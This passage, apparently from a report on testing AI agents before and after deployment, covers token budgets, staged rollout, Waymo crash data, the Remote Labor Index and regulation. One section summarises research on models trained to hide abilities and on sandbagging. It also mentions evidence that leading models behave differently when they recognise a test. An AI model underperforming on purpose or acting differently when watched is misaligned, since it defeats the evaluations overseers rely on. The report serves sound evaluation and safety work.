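| Narrow cybersecurity tasks, leading models | From 2.5 to 50 million tokens | The 80% time horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14 |
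| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | Up to 10 million tokens | Every model levelled off within its usual budget |

The 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation, because the longest of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks takes a person 12 hours. In these tests, the model also got feedback from the harness on whether it had succeeded, and it could keep trying if it hadn't. A real attacker often gets that feedback, but the refund agent doesn't, so the shop shouldn't expect a similar gain from a larger budget. AISI found that extra computation helped most where agents could check their own work, for example by running code.

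A fixed token budget is most likely to cut off long tasks. In AISI's cybersecurity tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needed rose roughly in proportion to how long the task would take a person. No model finished AISI's 20-hour simulated attack on fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded failures even for models that could finish with more.

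If scores are still rising when the budget runs out, the last score is only a lower bound. AISI is trying to establish "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more tokens still allow a model to solve harder tasks. But scores can also level off because a limit on turns or running time stops the model from using its extra tokens, as McFadyen and colleagues point out. Chance can hide an improvement too. If doubling the budget gives a model a 10% chance of solving each of 20 unsolved tasks, it still has a 12% chance of solving none of them.

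### Models trained to hide an ability

More tokens won't help if the model has an ability that it doesn't use. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested whether evaluators could recover hidden abilities. They trained each model to perform well when its prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the better performance without the password.

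Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, usually worked if the examples were good. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, one correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. Demonstrations from one subject also tended to restore performance in others, so an auditor didn't need examples for every ability that might be hidden.

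Demonstrations from a weak model worked less well. Performance often stayed far below the level that the password unlocked, no matter how many demonstrations there were. Even good demonstrations left a large gap when the task was to explain mistakes in code. Rewarding correct answers without showing the model any also often worked, but it went badly in mathematics when the locked model imitated a model so weak that it seldom produced a correct answer to reward.

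Greenblatt and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing the demonstrations, which is a serious limitation for tests of the most capable models. Their experiments used models that are small and old by current standards, and abilities hidden for other reasons may be harder to recover than ones locked with a password.

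Deliberate underperformance in a test is called sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and a second team tried to identify which ones. The second team classified only one model correctly at first, and two once its members could train the models themselves.

Restoring performance was easier than detecting sandbagging. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved the honest ones too. A higher score after training is therefore not reliable proof that a model was sandbagging, though auditors can still use it to measure what the model can do. The experiment included only ten models, some from a practice round, and one team of auditors, so it was too small to show how often these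 methods would work elsewhere.

Taylor and colleagues also cite evidence that leading models can recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently as a result. Failures on obviously artificial cases are therefore weaker evidence than failures on cases that look real. The shop can reduce this problem by testing the model on real customers' emails and leaving out anything that would reveal that it is a test.

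### Arguing that a system can't do harm

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The UK nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one that uses an inability argument, which holds that an AI system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* notes that people make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show a system is safe.

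Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, spelled out the argument for cyberattacks:

1. The developer identifies the easiest ways in which the system could enable serious harm, such as helping someone with technical skills but little knowledge of security to attack critical infrastructure.
2. Evaluators choose proxy tasks that predict success at such attacks. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system.
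3. Tests show that the system doesn't raise this person's performance to that of someone with one to three years of security experience.
4. The evaluators elicited the system's abilities well enough, and it wasn't sandbagging.
5. The developer watches for new kinds of attack, revises the argument when circumstances change and can take the system offline in an emergency.

The first step assumes a system that fails at the easiest attacks will also fail at harder ones. This is reasonable for people, but AI abilities are more uneven. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, even though they did better on average. An evaluator should therefore include some harder attacks in case the order of difficulty is different for the model.

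Goemans and colleagues require the proxy tasks to be good predictors of real attacks, but a task can meet that requirement without being easier than a real attack. The argument would be stronger if each proxy were a step that no real attack could skip, because a system that can't complete that step can't complete the attack alone. Even then, an attacker could do that step and leave the rest to the system. The argument's third step has a similar weakness, since volunteers in an experiment may be less determined than real attackers.

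Progress since 2024 has most weakened the inability argument, which is the claim that tests show a model has too little ability to be dangerous. AISI warned that confidence in this argument should fall as scores approach the level that evaluators consider dangerous. The argument is now difficult to make about cyberattacks for the strongest models, because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra got through AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. Developers of such models need other arguments, for example that their safeguards prevent misuse.

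Goemans and colleagues considered sandbagging very unlikely in the models of 2024, but by the end of 2025 Taylor and colleagues wrote that leading models already had many of the abilities it requires. To allow for imperfect elicitation, Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the danger threshold conservatively. The margin may have to be very large. Under Ord's model, a system with an 80% horizon of $h$ hours completes an attack that takes a person $L$ hours with probability

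$$0.8^{L/h} .$$

An AI system with a one-hour horizon has about a 1% chance of completing a 20-hour attack. If a larger budget makes the horizon seven times longer, as it did for leading models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the chance rises to 53%.

The template sets no expiry date for the argument and relies on monitoring and revision to keep it up to date. Monitoring may detect an attack only after it has done damage, and the developer can't recall a model whose weights are already public. Goemans and colleagues recognise both problems and say that such a model needs a more future-proof analysis before release.

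### How long a verdict of "cannot" lasts

Better harnesses and cheaper tokens can make a released model more capable in use, even if its weights stay the same. A single confirmed success would overturn a verdict that the model can't do a task. Evaluators should also reconsider the verdict if someone finds a fault in the test, if a new harness or further training improves results on similar tasks, or if attackers can afford a much larger budget than the one tested.

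Each new model needs its own test, but the rate of progress suggests roughly how long a conclusion about leading models in general will remain safe. A model's chance of completing the 20-hour attack stays below 1% only if its 80% horizon is under 58 minutes. Suppose the best current model has a horizon of 10 minutes, even with a generous budget. AISI had estimated that horizons on its cybersecurity tasks doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, new models would reach 58 minutes in about a year. If the trend were 60% steeper, as AISI found for recent models with larger budgets, it would take seven and a half months. Both estimates could be too long, because AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had significantly outperformed its earlier trend, and METR's results suggest that success falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict.

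An evaluator could therefore record an invented result like this:

> In tests from 1 to 14 November 2026, this model failed all 60 attempts at the simulated attack. It had a command line, a web browser and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Progress through the attack levelled off at 20 million tokens, and training on ten correct demonstrations of similar attacks made no difference. Reviewers found no broken tools or refusals in the attempts. This result expires on 1 May 2027, or earlier if a new harness or further training substantially improves the model's results on similar tasks.

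Sixty failures in that setup are still consistent with a success rate of up to 4.9%. An attacker who could make 20 attempts might then have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so the developer would need far more attempts, or another kind of evidence, before treating the model as harmless.

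## Do test results hold once the system is in use?

The refund agent can pass a fair, well-graded test and still do worse on live mail, because the mix of requests may be different. Suppose one version of the agent gets 99% of simple requests right and 80% of disputed ones. When a tenth of the mail is disputed, its success rate is

$$0.9 \times 99\% + 0.1 \times 80\% = 97.1\% .$$

When 40% of the mail is disputed, the same calculation gives 91.4%. At the shop's usual values of a 5-dollar gain for a correct reply and a 100-dollar loss for a wrong one, the agent earns about 2 dollars per email with the first mix and loses about 4 dollars with the second. It loses money once disputed requests exceed about 20% of the mail.

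The shop can work this out without running the agent again, by counting how many requests of each kind now arrive and reweighting the old results. But reweighting assumes that the agent still does as well on each kind of request as it did in the test. Suppose 40% of January's requests are disputed, and staff find that the agent got only 88% of all requests right. The new mix explains 5.7 points of the fall from 97.1%. The other 3.4 points mean that the agent did worse on at least one kind of request than it did in the test, perhaps because January's disputes were harder.

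### Why the same kind of request gets harder

People who collect test emails tend to leave out the ones that nobody can understand. Real customers forget the order number, attach a photo of the wrong item or spread one request across three emails.

Customers also adapt to the agent. If replies arrive within seconds, more people may ask for refunds they don't expect to get. The shop may move simple returns to a web form, which leaves the agent with the difficult ones. The agent's tools can change as well, for example when a programmer renames a field in the order database. The model can also change, when the company that runs it retires an old version.

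The people who check the agent's replies may become less careful after reading hundreds of correct ones. Drivers have this problem with cars that steer and brake by themselves but need supervision. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an article from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, notes that the monotony of supervising leads to attention fatigue and that many drivers trust the technology too much. If the agent is right 97% of the time and reviewers catch 90% of its mistakes, 0.3% of customers get a wrong reply. If the reviewers catch only 50%, that share rises to 1.5%, even though the agent is as accurate as before.

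### From silent running to full release

The shop can look for such problems while limiting the damage by giving the agent responsibility in stages:

| Stage | What the shop learns | What it still doesn't know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent running: the agent drafts replies, but staff answer every customer | The success rate on the current mix of mail | How customers react to the agent's replies |
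| Limited release: staff approve each reply before it goes out | How customers react, and what reviewers have to correct | How the agent does without reviewers |
| Randomised comparison: chance decides whether the agent or staff answer | Whether using the agent changes complaints, wrong payments and costs | Whether the result will last |
| Full release with monitoring | Whether the success rate is falling | How often very rare failures happen |

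Silent running tests only the first reply in a conversation. If the agent would have asked for a photograph but the clerk didn't, nobody finds out what the agent would have done with it. The harness also has to block real payments at this stage, so the last step of the job remains untested.

In the limited release, the shop should choose at random which emails the agent answers. If staff pick the ones that look manageable, the agent's success rate will be higher than it would be on all the mail. The shop should also keep the agent's original drafts, because the replies customers receive are the work of both the agent and its reviewers.

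The randomised comparison should assign customers rather than emails, so that nobody gets answers from both the agent and the staff. The groups can need to be large. If 3% of customers complain after a reply from staff, the shop needs about 3,800 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 2% with the agent.

Before the agent starts answering alone, the shop should write a rule for when to withdraw it, so that nobody can explain away a bad week. Suppose staff check 300 random replies each week and withdraw the agent if ten or more are wrong. An agent that stays 99% correct has about a 5% chance of being withdrawn by mistake within a year. If its success rate falls to 95%, there is a 93% chance that staff will withdraw it after the first week's check. If the rate falls to 97%, this takes two or three weeks on average. For the worst errors, such as sending out the customer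 list, a single case should be enough to withdraw the agent.

### Failures that nobody reports

Complaints are a poor substitute for these checks. A customer will probably write again after getting €45 too little, but probably not after getting €45 too much. If the agent declines a valid request, the customer may give up.

Suppose the agent sends 10,000 replies in a month. Forty customers complain, and 30 of them are right, which suggests a success rate of 99.7%. Staff then check 500 replies drawn at random from the other 9,960 and find six mistakes, or 1.2%, which implies about 120 mistakes among all 9,960. Adding the 30 known mistakes brings the total to about 150, so the success rate is about 98.5%, and complaints revealed only about a fifth of the failures. This estimate is imprecise because the sample contained only six mistakes, and the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about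 97.1% to 99.3%.

Staff can check risky replies more often than others if they weight the mistakes they find. If they check one in five disputed refunds and one in fifty simple ones, each mistake on a disputed refund counts as five and each mistake on a simple one as fifty. They need to see the order record as well as the email, because a polite and well-argued reply may still give the wrong amount.

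### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the fullest example of field evidence and of how hard it is to interpret. In 2016 the research organisation RAND examined whether test driving could show that such cars are safe. RAND's *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This is the zero-failure rule applied to miles rather than emails. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

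RAND's calculation uses no information about the car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, a contributor who signs as Lorenzo raises the usual Bayesian objection that engineers' precautions justify some confidence before the car reaches the road. He concedes that strong claims are still hard to prove.

By the end of June 2026, the taxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. That is almost RAND's figure of 275 million miles, but it doesn't settle the question about deaths. RAND's figure assumes no fatal crashes, and Waymo doesn't yet report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison.

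Less severe crashes are more common, so there is enough mileage to compare them. Waymo publishes these rates for crashes on surface streets, whoever was at fault:

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

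Waymo's cars had about 180 crashes with injuries, compared with about 1,020 expected at the human rate over the same mileage. They had three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate.

Waymo calculated these figures itself, from crash reports it must file with the US road safety regulator. It publishes the data so others can repeat the calculation, and has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. IIHS made an independent comparison for 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. Per mile, they had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

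The IIHS researchers had to judge which incidents a reasonable person would have reported, since companies also had to report trivial ones, such as a car scraping its underside as it entered a car park. They counted 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes as reportable. The true number would have to be about 200 for Waymo's crash rate to match that of human drivers, so moderate errors of judgement can't explain the difference. But the difference varied by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

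### Is the human benchmark fair?

Human drivers don't report all their crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. This estimate is national, and the true share may differ between cities. Even without this correction, Waymo's cars would have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would also be useful, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. The closest available evidence compares Waymo with drivers of newer cars, which usually have better safety features. In a study of insurance claims covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general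 and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars.

Another objection is that a taxi company chooses where to drive, which can bias the comparison in either direction. Imagine a city where people have two crashes per million miles in the suburbs and eight in the centre. They drive 80% of their miles in the suburbs, so the city's average is 3.2. A driverless taxi that drives 80% of its miles in the centre and has four crashes per million miles looks 25% worse than that average. But people with the taxi's mix of miles would have 6.8, so the taxi's crash rate is 41% lower than theirs would be.

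Waymo reweights its human benchmark in this way, using crash rates and mileage for small areas of each city. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the available human mileage is an annual average. If its cars drive less at night than people do, the comparison overstates their relative safety.

The human benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to cancel out an 82% reduction, and none of these objections is evidence of an error that large. But the comparison excludes freeways and covers only cities that get hardly any snow. The cars can also request help from remote staff in unusual situations, so the results measure the cars and staff together. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate their crash rates.

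An average can hide weak points here too. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark for collisions at junctions, but only 48% fewer for rear-end collisions. Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and they include some in which another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind.

### Agents on paid work

Agents that do office work have no comparable public record. The closest is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built from freelance projects such as architectural plans, advertisements and data analysis. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects that professionals had already completed. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost 200 dollars. For each project, three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's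 work as at least as good.

When the index began in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, the highest published score, though the leaderboard doesn't yet include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. Scale AI gives no confidence intervals. For 240 projects, the Wilson method gives intervals of 1.1% to 5.3% for the first score and 11.8% to 21.0% for the second, so chance can't explain the rise.

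Better models may not explain all of the improvement either. The first agents had a budget of 30 dollars per project, while Fable 5 had 150. It also had a full desktop computer with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised its work until it was acceptable or the money ran out. A client who hires the whole system can ignore whether the model or its setup improved, but the difference matters to anyone using the index to measure how fast models improve. Cost also matters to the client. If Fable 5 spent its whole budget on every project, each success would cost about 950 dollars, while the professionals charged an average of 633.

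The software tasks behind METR's time horizons get harder for agents as they take people longer, but these projects didn't. Agents took minutes to finish some artwork and programming that would take a person hours, but they failed at tasks a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music.

The index is still a test, even though its projects come from the market. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the tasks in the index and two similar benchmarks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores wouldn't show that AI can take over whole professions. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to clients, including customer service, so we can learn little from it about how well AI handles refund requests.

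The success rates on research tasks in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) come closer to field evidence, because OpenAI's staff had delegated the tasks as part of their work. Part of the rise in these rates since March may come from changes in what staff delegate, and that effect could be large. Suppose that monitoring training runs (79% success) and writing code to run models (25%) were the only two kinds of task, and that agents got no better at either. If the share of monitoring tasks doubled from 20% to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47%.

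Some results recorded as successes may also turn out to be failures. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

### Do regulators require a particular success rate?

Regulators of medical devices ask for evidence that a device is safe and works for its intended use, but they set no general accuracy figure for AI, so the target depends on the device. In 2018, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its maker had fixed the targets before the trial. The program had to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it, and it achieved about 87% and 90%. The EU's medical-device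 rules, in force since 2021, require a device to perform as its manufacturer intends and the manufacturer to keep collecting evidence after the device goes on sale.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime, but it doesn't set a number either. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but a refund agent wouldn't normally count as one. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses like hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

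A declared accuracy is useful to a buyer only if the provider also declares the mix of cases it was measured on. The refund agent's vendor could truthfully declare 97.1% accuracy to a shop where the agent will be 91.4% accurate because the mix of cases is different.

The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a plan that lists future changes to a system and the tests each change must pass. Once the FDA approves the plan, changes that follow it need no new application. The AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification.

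### Testing again after an update

Good results in use are evidence about the versions of a system that achieved them. Waymo combines its 271 million miles across many software releases, because each release alone has too few miles for a precise comparison. It assesses a new release before it goes on the road by checking the vehicle, its driving and the surrounding operations against set criteria. Waymo later uses the crash record to judge whether that process works.

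How much the shop has to retest depends on what the change could affect. If the return period drops from 30 days to 14, most of the new tests should involve purchases between two and five weeks old. A new model could change the agent's behaviour on any email, so it needs the full set of tests, including repeated attempts, variants and a period of silent running. Even a small change to the instructions should be tested on a random sample of all mail, because the model processes the instructions together and a sentence about gift cards may affect how it treats damaged goods.

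The shop can save work by running the old and new versions on the same recent emails. If both make the same decision and pay the same sum, they are either both right or both wrong, so staff only have to judge the emails on which the versions differ. If they differ on 15 of 3,000 emails, the share of correct decisions can have changed by at most half a percentage point. If the new version is right on 11 of those 15 and the old one on the other four, the share has risen by about 0.2 points. Staff should also read some of the other replies, because the explanation to the customer may have changed even where the sum hasn't. They should also run the old version twice on the same emails to see how many differences arise by chance.

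A small change in the average can hide new failures on particular tasks, as AISI found with newer models, so the shop should compare results for each kind of request.

The grader may need a new check too. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched people's verdicts on four earlier systems, which had a combined success rate of 3.3%. On two newer models, it greatly overestimated success:

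| Model | Success according to people | Success according to the automatic judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

One reason is that the newer models' work looked better than it was. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude 3D model that didn't match it. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to notice either problem. The automatic judge still ranked the systems in nearly the right order, so it could help a shop choose between two agents, but not decide whether either was good enough.

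The company that runs the model may change its software or settings without the shop knowing. The shop can ask for a fixed version of the model and run the same hundred old emails through the agent every night. If the sums the agent pays usually change on at most one email but suddenly change on five, staff can go back to approving every reply until they find out why.
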